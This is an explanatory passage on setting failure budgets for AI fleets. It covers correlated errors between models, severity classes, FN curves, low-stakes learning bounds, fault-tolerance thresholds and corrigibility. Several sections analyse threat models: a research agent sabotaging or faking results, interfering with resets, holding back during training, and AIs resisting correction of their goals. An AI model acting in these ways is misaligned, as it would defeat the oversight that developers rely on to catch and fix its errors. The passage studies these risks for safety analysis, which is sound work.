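Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

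Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work alone.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

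In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs shared a geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

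Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst groups failed on 419 cases, because two of their three programs failed on the same inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems to measure how much of the benefit of voting remains when failures overlap. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all five programs, voting gave only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest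 values a problem allowed. This matters for catastrophic failures, which seem more likely to begin in unusual situations than in routine ones.

### Models from different companies

Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, better models could make fewer errors, but combining them could give less protection.

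In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and because forecasters who all miss an unforeseeable event will have correlated errors even if they think differently.

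This evidence suggests that a country whose hospitals and banks use models from five companies has much less than five times the diversity of a country that uses models from one company, though none of it measures harmful actions.

### The same average rate with different risks

The ten-year fleet in the previous section takes 3.65 × 10¹³ consequential actions. Suppose catastrophic failures happen at an average rate of 10⁻¹³ per action. If they are independent, the fleet should have between three and four of them, and the chance of at least one is

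1 − (1 − 10⁻¹³)^(3.65 × 10¹³) ≈ 1 − e^(−3.65) ≈ 97%

Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contains a shared flaw that makes it fail at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per action, and that it never fails otherwise. The average rate is still 10⁻¹³, but the chance of any failure is only about 0.1%. If the flaw exists, the fleet has about 3,650 failures. They would happen about once a day if their triggers were spread evenly over the ten years. If the trigger is a particular date or a message that spreads online, thousands could happen in one afternoon.

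| Chance of a shared flaw | Failure rate per action with the flaw | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures if the flaw exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10⁻¹³ | 97% | 3.65 |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻¹² | 10% | 36.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% | 3,650 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001% | 3.65 million |

Every row has the same average rate and the same expected number of failures. Readers cannot tell from the average alone whether a catastrophe is almost certain or very unlikely, or whether there would be four catastrophes or four million.

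In the previous section, a 1 in 1,000 budget for any catastrophe gave a limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per action. The third row meets that budget with an average failure rate about 3,650 times higher. Dividing a budget by the number of actions is therefore a cautious way to limit the chance of any failure. That chance cannot exceed *N* × *p*, however the failures are related. But dividing the budget this way does not limit how many failures happen together.

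Which row is worst depends on how much harm each failure does. If a single failure would kill everyone, the first row is by far the worst, because later failures could do no further harm. If each failure blacks out a city, a country could probably cope with four blackouts in ten years but perhaps not with 3,650, especially if they happened at once.

For a given average failure rate, correlation between failures lowers the chance of harm when one failure is enough to cause it, but raises that chance when an agent, its checker and an emergency shutdown must all fail. A developer who runs everything on one model may therefore have fewer separate accidents, but the safeguards are more likely to fail when an accident starts.

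### Limiting the chance of a shared flaw

A failure target should therefore include at least two numeric limits, one on the rate of scattered errors and one on the chance that a model has a flaw that would cause many failures across the fleet. If a regulator splits the 1 in 1,000 budget equally between them, the limit for scattered errors is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per action. The limit for shared flaws is 1 in 2,000 over ten years, or 1 in 40,000 for each of 20 successive models.

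The chance of a shared flaw is much harder to estimate than an error rate. A billion actions by one model give a lot of information about its common errors, but they are evidence about only one model. To observe directly that one model in 1,000 has a serious flaw, researchers would need to study thousands of models. Even then, the models would not be independent, because developers reuse data and training methods, and a flaw can pass from one model to the next.

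Using several models can limit the damage from a flaw. Suppose two unrelated models each run half the fleet, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the flaw in the third row. The chance that at least one has it rises to about 1 in 500, but a flaw in one model causes about 1,825 failures instead of 3,650, so the expected total is unchanged. Using two models helps when many failures at once would be much worse than the same number spread out, and when the other half of the fleet can keep essential services running. It does not help if even one failure is too many, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that two models from different companies may share the flaw anyway.

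## Weighting failures by severity and by whether they can be undone

A single failure rate counts a misspelled name and a fatal prescription equally. Suppose an agent writes a thousand emails for every prescription, and an update halves its email mistakes but doubles its prescription errors. Its overall failure rate falls by almost half, although the agent has become more dangerous. A single limit would also be either much too strict for typing errors or much too loose for catastrophes. Engineers therefore grade failures by severity and set stricter limits for the worse ones.

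### Aviation's severity classes

Aviation's one in a billion per flight hour is the strictest of four limits. The FAA matches each class of failure condition to a probability:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
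| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each class must be 100 times rarer than the one above it in the table. A crash that kills 100 people once in a billion hours causes the same average number of deaths as an accident that kills one person once in 10 million hours, so the last 100-fold step roughly matches the increase in harm. But a crash that kills two people is in the same class as one that kills 500, and so has the same limit. The worst AI failures could kill anywhere from a handful of people to everyone, so the most severe class would be much too broad for AI.

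### Plotting frequency against deaths

Regulators of chemical plants and dams often use a continuous scale instead. An *FN curve* shows, for each number of deaths *n*, how often per year accidents kill at least that many people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a factor of ten. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual form of the limit:

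yearly frequency of accidents killing *n* or more ≤ C / nᵅ

*C* is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, and α (alpha) sets how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, the line has a slope of −1, and an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer. With *C* at 1 in 1,000, the limits are:

| Deaths | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
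| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

A slope of −1 gives the same weight to one accident with 1,000 deaths as to 1,000 accidents with one death. For a plant exactly on that line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people cause as many deaths on average as accidents that kill 1 to 10, and the same is true of each further tenfold range. On a slope of −2, accidents in each range cause a tenth as many deaths as those in the range below it. The calculation that turned a refinery's limit for one death into a 1 in 80 trillion limit for extinction used a slope of −1.

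The Netherlands adopted the slope of −2 in the table for hazardous plants. Flanders used the same slope but allowed ten times the frequency. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives two practical reasons for a steep line. A very large accident overwhelms the emergency services, so each victim is less likely to survive, and it can damage a small community beyond repair. The agency admitted that neither reason can be quantified and that there is no specific argument for a slope of exactly −2. It suggested that the line could be flatter for accidents with up to about five deaths and steeper above 500 to 1,000.

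British officials were more sceptical of adding an explicit penalty for large accidents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of major chemical sites to assume a slope of −1. It noted that research had questioned such a penalty, and preferred the average number of deaths as a measure. Dutch authorities no longer have to use the FN curve under a new environment act, in force since January 2024 (Gemeenteblad, 2024). They must still consider the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people (NIPV, *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, 2020).

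For AI, the case for a steep line is stronger at the top of the scale than in the middle. Other regions can help a city recover from a disaster, but nobody is left to help after extinction, and the loss includes every future generation. A steep line also penalises flaws that copies share. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal that adds three times the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to the expected number of deaths. The fleet from the previous section averages 3.65 failures in ten years. If each failure kills one person and failures are independent, the score is about 9. If the failures all come from one shared flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, the score is about 350, although the average is the same.

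### When nobody can do much damage quickly

An FN curve counts deaths, which are permanent, so it can leave out recovery. Many AI failures are at least partly reversible, and the harm they do depends on how soon someone notices. If an agent sets a wrong price that loses $1,000 an hour, the mistake costs $1,000 if staff catch it after an hour and $720,000 if they catch it after 30 days.

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a *low-stakes setting*, in which no small number of decisions can do great harm, and worked out how much an imperfect AI could cost there. The argument uses three quantities:

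- ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can cost, if the AI behaves well afterwards.
- *k* is the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on the results of a given decision.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

Compared with an aligned AI, the total loss is then at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T

"Of the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Suppose that factor is 1, a purchasing agent can lose at most $10 per decision, and its developers retrain it every 100 decisions. Over 100 million decisions, it loses up to $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, it loses up to $100 million, or 1 cent per decision. The total keeps rising, but the average loss per decision falls toward zero because the agent learns from its mistakes.

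The argument has three steps:

1. Start with an aligned AI and replace its decisions with the real AI's, one at a time. The total loss is the sum of what each replacement costs.
2. Treat each cost as a training signal. For a learner that adjusts after every example, mathematicians have proved that the total excess cost grows no faster than √T if the loss is *convex*, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms.
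3. Allow for the delay before retraining, during which the AI can repeat a mistake. This multiplies the bound by up to *k*.

The √T bound is reasonable to expect for modern AI but isn't proven, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Developers also need a way to score decisions correctly on average, which is difficult when the AI knows more than they do. And the AI must not be able to corrupt its own training or seize control before the next retraining. If these conditions are met, developers don't have to foresee every strange situation. When the world changes, the AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it with limited harm.

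The argument fails for irreversible acts because ρ becomes enormous. If one decision could destroy $100 trillion of wealth, the same formula gives a maximum loss of $100 quintillion, far more than the value of everything people own. Retraining also comes too late if there are no later decisions to average over.

A low-stakes setting is not necessarily safe either. Even if there were so many safeguards that any large change took thousands of small steps, people who couldn't understand what the AI was doing might approve every step and still end up with a terrible outcome.

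### Too few errors to do harm

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute used the low-stakes setting in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. They imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research, which the agent might sabotage, for instance by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre.

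The developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and training rewards whichever side convinces a judge. The first three claims of the safety case are that the agent has learned to debate well, that good debaters are mostly honest, and that continued training keeps the agent's error rate below a fraction ε (epsilon). The fourth claim is that this error rate is low enough, because sabotage needs at least *Z* bad actions and the agent cannot take that many before the reset. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile agent had chosen it to do the most damage.

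They give no numbers, but a binomial calculation shows how the claim might work. Suppose the agent takes *n* = 1,000 actions per run, errs on 1 in 1,000, and needs ten bad actions for sabotage. If errors are independent, the chance of at least *Z* errors is

P(X ≥ Z) = Σ C(n, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = Z to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* actions out of *n*. The result is about 1 in 9 million per run. The table changes one assumption at a time.

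| Assumption | Chance of enough errors for sabotage |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.1%, Z = 10, reset after every run | 1 in 9 million |
| ε = 1% | 54% |
| Z = 3 | 8% |
| Resets fail, so errors add up over ten runs | 54% |
| Z = 1 | 63% |

Independence matters even more than the table suggests. An agent could make ten errors in one run out of ten and none in the others. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but it would complete its sabotage in 10% of runs, nearly a million times as often as the binomial calculation implies. A limit on the long-run average cannot rule this out. Developers would need evidence that the limit holds within every run, so that the agent could make only one error per run and never reach ten.

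*Z* is also hard to estimate. Buhl and colleagues would rely on experts to work out how an agent might sabotage a paper, but continued training could make the agent more capable and so need fewer bad actions to succeed. It could also slip misleading but technically true statements into many papers over a long period. Resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across runs, but the agent might interfere with the resets. Copies of the same model might make compatible errors without communicating.

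Some errors may survive any amount of training. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in a version of the low-stakes bound with a second term:

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

Here ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. For the purchasing agent, with ε′ at 1 in 10,000, both terms reach $1 billion after a trillion decisions. After that, the permanent errors cost more, and the average loss stops falling toward zero. The fleet of 10 million copies would pass a trillion consequential actions in about 100 days.

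The researchers don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back during training. They accept that the fourth claim fails by definition if one bad action is enough. For such cases, they suggest having the agent propose many candidate actions and training it on those before it carries any of them out. They expect this to help with high-stakes decisions but not to solve the problem.

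### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Most learning algorithms work by trial and error, which is dangerous when some actions are fatal. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) gives the example of an agent with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one.

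The earlier paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) asked whether a mentor could solve the problem. (Russell also proposed the extinction limits discussed earlier.) In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never sees. The agent can only ask the mentor what to do in the current situation. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* rounds minus the agent's chance.

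Their first result, a negative one, is that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the mentor would certainly survive, but the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. They prove this by dividing all possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one region doesn't help in another. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 regions, and the agent has asked for help in 1,000 of the regions. In the rest it has to guess, and half its guesses are wrong. Even if a wrong guess carries only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

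Plaut and colleagues' second result is positive but needs more assumptions. An action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn. Their algorithm keeps a set of possible rules for imitating the mentor and favours those that have best predicted the mentor's choices. It asks for help occasionally at random, and also whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has taken only in situations too different from the current one. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help approach zero.

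Under the low-stakes bound, the total loss can grow as long as the average falls. Here the total extra risk of catastrophe goes to zero, as a target for irreversible harm requires. The 2025 paper adds that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor on average. This rules out trivial solutions, such as a self-driving car that is safe because it never moves.

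These guarantees may take a very long time to become useful. If *d* numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2d+1)), and the bound on the share of questions in proportion to T^(−1/(4d+2)). With one number, a trillion rounds reduce the bound on regret by a factor of 10,000 and the bound on questions by a factor of 100. With ten numbers, the factors are only about 4 and 2, before counting a logarithmic term that makes both bounds worse. Describing the situations faced by an agent running a company would take far more than ten numbers. These are upper limits, so a real agent could do better than the theorem guarantees.

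The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, who has to answer before the agent acts. A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot, but people may not know which of a superhuman system's plans are safe.

### A sample budget with four classes

A failure budget for AI could combine these ideas by giving each class of failure a limit and a deadline for someone to notice the failure and start repairing it. The illustrative budget below is for the fleet of 10 million copies, which takes 3.65 trillion consequential actions a year.

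| Class | Example | Limit per action | Limit for the fleet per year | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A $5 billing error | 1 in 10,000 | 365 million | One week |
| Serious but reversible | Wiping a database that has a backup | 1 in 100 million | 36,500 | One day |
| Serious and slow to detect | A security hole in widely used software | 1 in 10 billion | 365 | 30 days |
| Irreversible | An accident that kills 100,000 people or more | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | None; safeguards must stop it beforehand |

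The irreversible class needs a line that sets a lower frequency limit for deadlier accidents, instead of a single number, because one death is as permanent as 100,000. Suppose society tolerates ten fatal accidents a year from the whole fleet and chooses a slope of −1. Then the limit for accidents that kill 100,000 or more is 1 in 10,000 a year, as in the table. For eight billion deaths it is 1 in 800 million, which happens to fall within Russell's range for extinction. A fleet exactly on this line would cause about 230 deaths a year on average, mostly through very rare disasters. With a slope of −2, the average would be about 16 deaths a year, and the limit for 100,000 deaths would be 1 in a billion.

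### Small harms that add up

The trivial class allows a million failures a day. If each one overcharges a customer by $5, the fleet takes $1.8 billion a year from people, most of whom won't complain, without exceeding its limit. TU Delft warns that risk matrices, the coloured grids many companies use to grade hazards, generally leave out the cumulative effect of many possible events.

The budget therefore needs a cap on the total harm in each class as well as on the number of failures. Trivial failures with a common cause should also count as one large failure. A million unrelated billing errors partly cancel out because some favour the customer, but a million in the same direction are closer to fraud.

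### Failures that stay hidden

The failure rate multiplied by the detection time gives the average number of undiscovered failures. With 365 new security holes a year and 30 days to find each one, about 30 are undiscovered at any moment. If detection takes a year, 365 are undiscovered.

Late detection can also move a failure into a worse class. Suppose customers keep backups for 30 days. If 1% of the 36,500 databases wiped each year go unnoticed for longer than that, 365 a year are permanently lost.

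AI regulators could copy an aviation rule for hidden faults. When designers cannot eliminate such a fault, the FAA accepts the design if the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault can stay hidden is at most 1 in 1,000. A monitor that breaks once a year would meet this limit only if engineers always noticed within about nine hours. The FAA also treats the loss of a warning as a failure in itself, and classes it as major unless the manufacturer can justify a different classification. Under the same approach, a broken monitor would count against an AI failure budget even if no agent misbehaved while it was down.

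### Failures in the wrong class

The budget is most likely to fail where developers must judge in advance how bad a failure could be. Suppose one in a million failures they class as serious but reversible is really a catastrophe, perhaps because the wiped database controlled a dam. With 36,500 such failures a year, the fleet would cause a catastrophe about once in 27 years, 365 times as often as the irreversible class allows. To stay within that limit, developers could misjudge at most about one such failure in 365 million. For the trivial class, the limit would be about one in 3.65 trillion.

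Developers can classify each action by the worst it could do with the access the agent has. This is safer than imagining what might go wrong, which nobody can do accurately enough to classify failures. For example, an agent that can spend at most $100 and cannot reach any control system is unlikely to cause a disaster through a billing error. When developers are unsure, they can assume the worse class or have the agent ask a person before acting, as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does.

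Developers can also make more actions reversible. A bank can hold large transfers for a day, and a storage company can keep deleted files for a month. These delays move failures into a milder class without changing the model, if someone checks before the delay runs out. They also slow the work, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to shorten them.

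## Whether self-correcting AI can tolerate a fixed error rate

Delays and backups limit the harm an error does. A more ambitious hope is that AI systems could correct their own errors, so that a modest error rate would be good enough for any amount of work. The *threshold theorem* shows that a computer built from faulty parts can be made as reliable as desired if each part's error rate is below a fixed value. If something similar were true of AI, developers could meet a limit like 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ failures per action by getting the error rate below the threshold and using error correction to reduce it further.

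### Reliable computers from faulty parts

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be more reliable than its parts. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes his answer. The machine carries each signal in triplicate and takes a majority vote. The gates that count the votes can fail too, so a single final vote would bring the error rate back to that of one gate. The machine therefore keeps three copies throughout and takes a separate vote for each. If one voting gate fails, it spoils only one copy, which the next round of votes repairs.

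Suppose each part fails with probability *p*, and a group of parts fails only if at least two of them do. If *A* different pairs of faults could make the group fail, its error rate is at most about *A* × *p*². Engineers can then treat each group as a single part and build groups of groups. Each level squares the error rate and multiplies it by *A*, so after *k* levels it is

p_k = p_th × (p / p_th)^(2^k)

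where the threshold *p_th* is 1/*A*. With 100 dangerous pairs, the threshold is 1%.

| Levels | Parts that fail 0.1% of the time | Parts that fail 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 2% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 4% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Over 100%, so the formula no longer applies |

Above the threshold, each added level raises the error rate because the extra parts add more errors than they fix. Below it, a fourth level would cut the error rate from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸, which is lower than the limit per AI action. If each level replaces one part with seven, four levels need 2,401 parts, not counting the machinery for checking them. That is a lot of parts, but only seven times as many as three levels need.

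The threshold depends on the design. For circuits built from one common kind of gate, it is about 9%.

### The quantum version

Quantum computers made the question urgent because their parts fail often. They store information in *qubits*, which they cannot copy and usually disturb by measuring. Quantum codes therefore spread one qubit's information over several qubits, so that a check can locate an error without reading the information.

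Peter Shor showed how to compute with faulty qubits, but only if the error rate fell as the computation grew, which is physically unreasonable. In 1996, Aharonov and Ben-Or proved in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error* that quantum computation can tolerate a constant error rate below a threshold, which they put at roughly one in a million. They later published the full proof in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*.

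Thresholds have since risen a lot. In *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance*, Spencer, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a threshold of 0.1% to 1% for the surface code, a popular design. Current devices make roughly one error per 1,000 to 10,000 operations, so some are already below the threshold. But the surface code can need 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits for each reliable qubit.

### What the theorem assumes

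The standard proofs need roughly four things.

- **Errors are mostly independent and local.** Some correlation is fine, but the chance that any particular *m* parts all fail must be at most *p*ᵐ. If *p* is 0.1%, three given parts may fail together at most once in a billion tries. Designers also restrict which parts interact, so that one fault cannot spread through its whole group.
- **There is a defined correct state.** If a machine stores each bit three times, only 000 and 111 are valid. A reading of 010 is visibly wrong, and the repair is obvious.
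- **Fresh parts keep arriving.** Checking a quantum computer moves errors out of the data and into spare qubits, which the machine has to reset or replace.
- **Correction is simple enough to trust.** The correcting circuits can be faulty, but they must remove more errors than they add. Many quantum schemes also rely on an ordinary computer to interpret the checks, and assume that it never fails.

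The first assumption can be relaxed. Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill showed in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise* (2005) that a threshold still exists when every qubit can disturb every other, if the disturbance is weak and fades with distance.

Breuckmann, Golowich and Vazirani (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Adversarial Errors*, assumed an adversary who knows the whole circuit and can corrupt any parts it chooses at each step, up to a maximum number. In earlier schemes, this maximum grew with the cube root of the machine's size, so a machine with a million parts could tolerate around 100 corruptions per step. In the new scheme, it grows almost in proportion to the machine's size.

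The scheme spreads all the data over the whole machine, because if each piece were protected in its own group, the adversary could destroy one whole group. Protecting 100 qubits' worth of data this way could take about ten billion parts. The adversary can corrupt only a small fraction of the parts at each step, and it has no access to the ordinary computer that works out the corrections.

### Hagar's objection about real devices

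A proof that a device will work with enough parts leaves out other requirements. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (Hagar, 2026) lists five that the original theorem did not count: recalibrating a device that drifts, working out corrections in time, finishing before the qubits lose their information, supplying fresh parts, and providing the control power that suppresses noise before correction begins.

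Some of these drawbacks can already be measured. On one company's hardware, the error rate of the corrected data more than doubled when a single two-qubit gate was left uncalibrated for eight hours. Google's Willow processor took about 63 microseconds to work out a correction, while new checks arrived every 1.1 microseconds. Willow also had unexplained bursts of correlated errors about once an hour, which kept the error rate in one kind of code from falling below about 10⁻¹⁰. Three levels gave the same rate in the table, but on Willow more redundancy would not have lowered it.

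Hagar, a philosopher of physics, wants engineers to measure how much extra power each tenfold cut in errors takes as quantum computers grow. If the amount stays constant, the theorem describes real machines well. If it continues to rise, keeping the noise independent, as the theorem assumes, probably takes more and more power. Hagar does not claim that large quantum computers will fail. Willow's error correction worked about equally well throughout a 15-hour test, which Hagar acknowledges is good evidence for the optimists.

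### Neural networks on faulty chips

The theorem applies most directly to the hardware that runs an AI. Zlokapa and colleagues proved that a neural network made of unreliable artificial neurons also has an error threshold. Simple repetition is not enough when each neuron's output is slightly off rather than either right or wrong, because averaging 10,000 copies reduces that noise only 100-fold. They therefore used a more efficient code modelled on cells that track an animal's location.

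McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, looked for similar protection in language models. They trained thousands of models, the largest with about a billion weights, on simulated chips that randomly dropped parts of calculations. They then estimated how large a model on perfect hardware would need to be to perform equally well. As the faulty models grew, the share of their weights doing useful work first fell and then recovered. From this, they conjectured that language models also have a threshold, but their models were too small to settle the question.

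Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until faults became more common than they had been in training. Those trained without faults broke down quickly, and at high fault rates more training data could make them worse.

Error correction preserves whatever the network is computing, so it doesn't improve the model's goals. A model with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it just as reliably as a correct one.

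### Irving's argument

*Increasingly bizarre typos?*, a blog post by AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, extends the idea from hardware to thought. Irving argues that people correct their own errors unevenly, and in many areas not nearly enough to reach a threshold. He argues that an AI that designed itself could make its chance of error as small as it liked whenever it chose to.

One problem Irving raised with this is that "error" is a vague term when applied to thinking, and defining it in general may be as hard as specifying the AI. He replied that recognising a mistake is often much easier than having the right idea, and that correction can work wherever this is true. His example of a failure was climate change, where scientists had recognised the error but the political system did not act on what they knew.

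The other problem is that strict checking would suppress the loose associations that creative thought depends on. Irving suggested that an AI would normally work near the threshold, where some errors remain. For an important decision, it could recheck its reasoning until almost no errors were left.

The argument is fairly convincing for mathematics and programming, where a proof or a test can expose a mistake, but weaker for plans whose results take years to appear. It also depends on the AI trying to correct the error. An AI might fix an arithmetic mistake but not treat a goal its developers never intended as an error.

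### The basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano offered a reason to expect an AI to want its goals corrected. An AI is *corrigible*, in his broad sense, if it accepts correction and helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes. He argued that an ordinary agent builds successors that share its own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the next version to be more accurate.

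Developers would then only have to get an AI close enough to corrigibility. Christiano called the region around corrigibility a broad "basin of attraction", like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from any side. An AI's values might drift as it became more capable, but it would keep correcting the drift as long as it remained corrigible.

*0. CAST* (2024), by Max Harms of MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Most goals give an AI a reason to resist changes to them, but corrigibility doesn't, so an almost corrigible AI should help its developers make it fully corrigible. Unlike Christiano, Harms did not expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

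*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, a forum essay, makes a bolder version of this argument. It claims that any roughly aligned AI would understand that fallible people built it and that a mismatch with their wishes is a design flaw. AIs that build AIs could also return to an earlier specification when they noticed a copying error, which evolution cannot do. The essay's main evidence is that GPT-4 gave sensible answers about what an AI with the wrong goals should do. But this shows only that a model can describe the right behaviour, and a model that would resist correction could describe it equally well.

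Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin of corrigibility, and that designers would have to make such changes unlikely. He also set aside the problem of robustness. An AI that learns corrigibility from examples may fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations, and he wrote that corrigibility alone does not adequately protect against this.

### Testing the analogy

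Shared flaws are the clearest difference between AI models and von Neumann's gates. Suppose parts fail 0.1% of the time, and 1% of those failures come from a flaw that every part shares. Voting cannot catch these failures, so after three levels of voting the error rate is about 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, and more levels do not lower it. For copies of one model, the earlier evidence on shared mistakes suggests that shared flaws cause much more than 1% of failures. Using different models lowers this limit on the error rate but probably does not remove it.

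AI agents are also less isolated than gates. They read one another's messages and often work from the same files, so one agent's false belief can reach all the others. Developers could copy the quantum designs and restrict which agents communicate, though the agents would then cooperate somewhat less well.

Fresh parts are easier to supply, because a developer can reload a saved copy of a model to remove any confusion that built up during a long task. But the saved copy still has every flaw from training.

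The corrector is a bigger problem. Unlike a voting gate, an AI that reviews another AI's values judges them by its own. If both have the same wrong goal, the reviewer will approve of it. Even Breuckmann and colleagues' adversary could not interfere with the computer that worked out the corrections. A human overseer could make the corrections instead, but only for work that people understand well enough to judge.

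Values also have no agreed code, whereas a tripled bit has only two valid readings, 000 and 111. Wei Dai made this point in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). A corrigible AI moves towards what its overseer wants, but the overseer may be wrong too. Dai's examples include people who give too much weight to a current ideology, and powerful people who prefer advisers who agree with them. Concluding that a corrigible AI is safe therefore seems to require a second basin, around the values people ought to have, that would pull both the overseer and the AI towards those values.

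One commenter thought such a basin might exist if developers were careful. The commenter believed that broad principles of reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular values, and that a system that started with good enough principles might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, because by a generous estimate only about three people were working full-time on the question.

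### When fixing visible faults stops helping

Jeremy Gillen made a more practical objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). In practice, the basin depends on developers testing an AI, finding a problem, understanding it and fixing it. Gillen expected this process to "run out of fuel" before it reached the flaws that matter most.

He compared the problem to that of a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder soon finds and fixes leaks and drag on the lake, and the remaining work is to estimate what waves, rust and salt will do, which takes a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm would come after it had helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. AI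 researchers have no good theory of how these experiences would change it.

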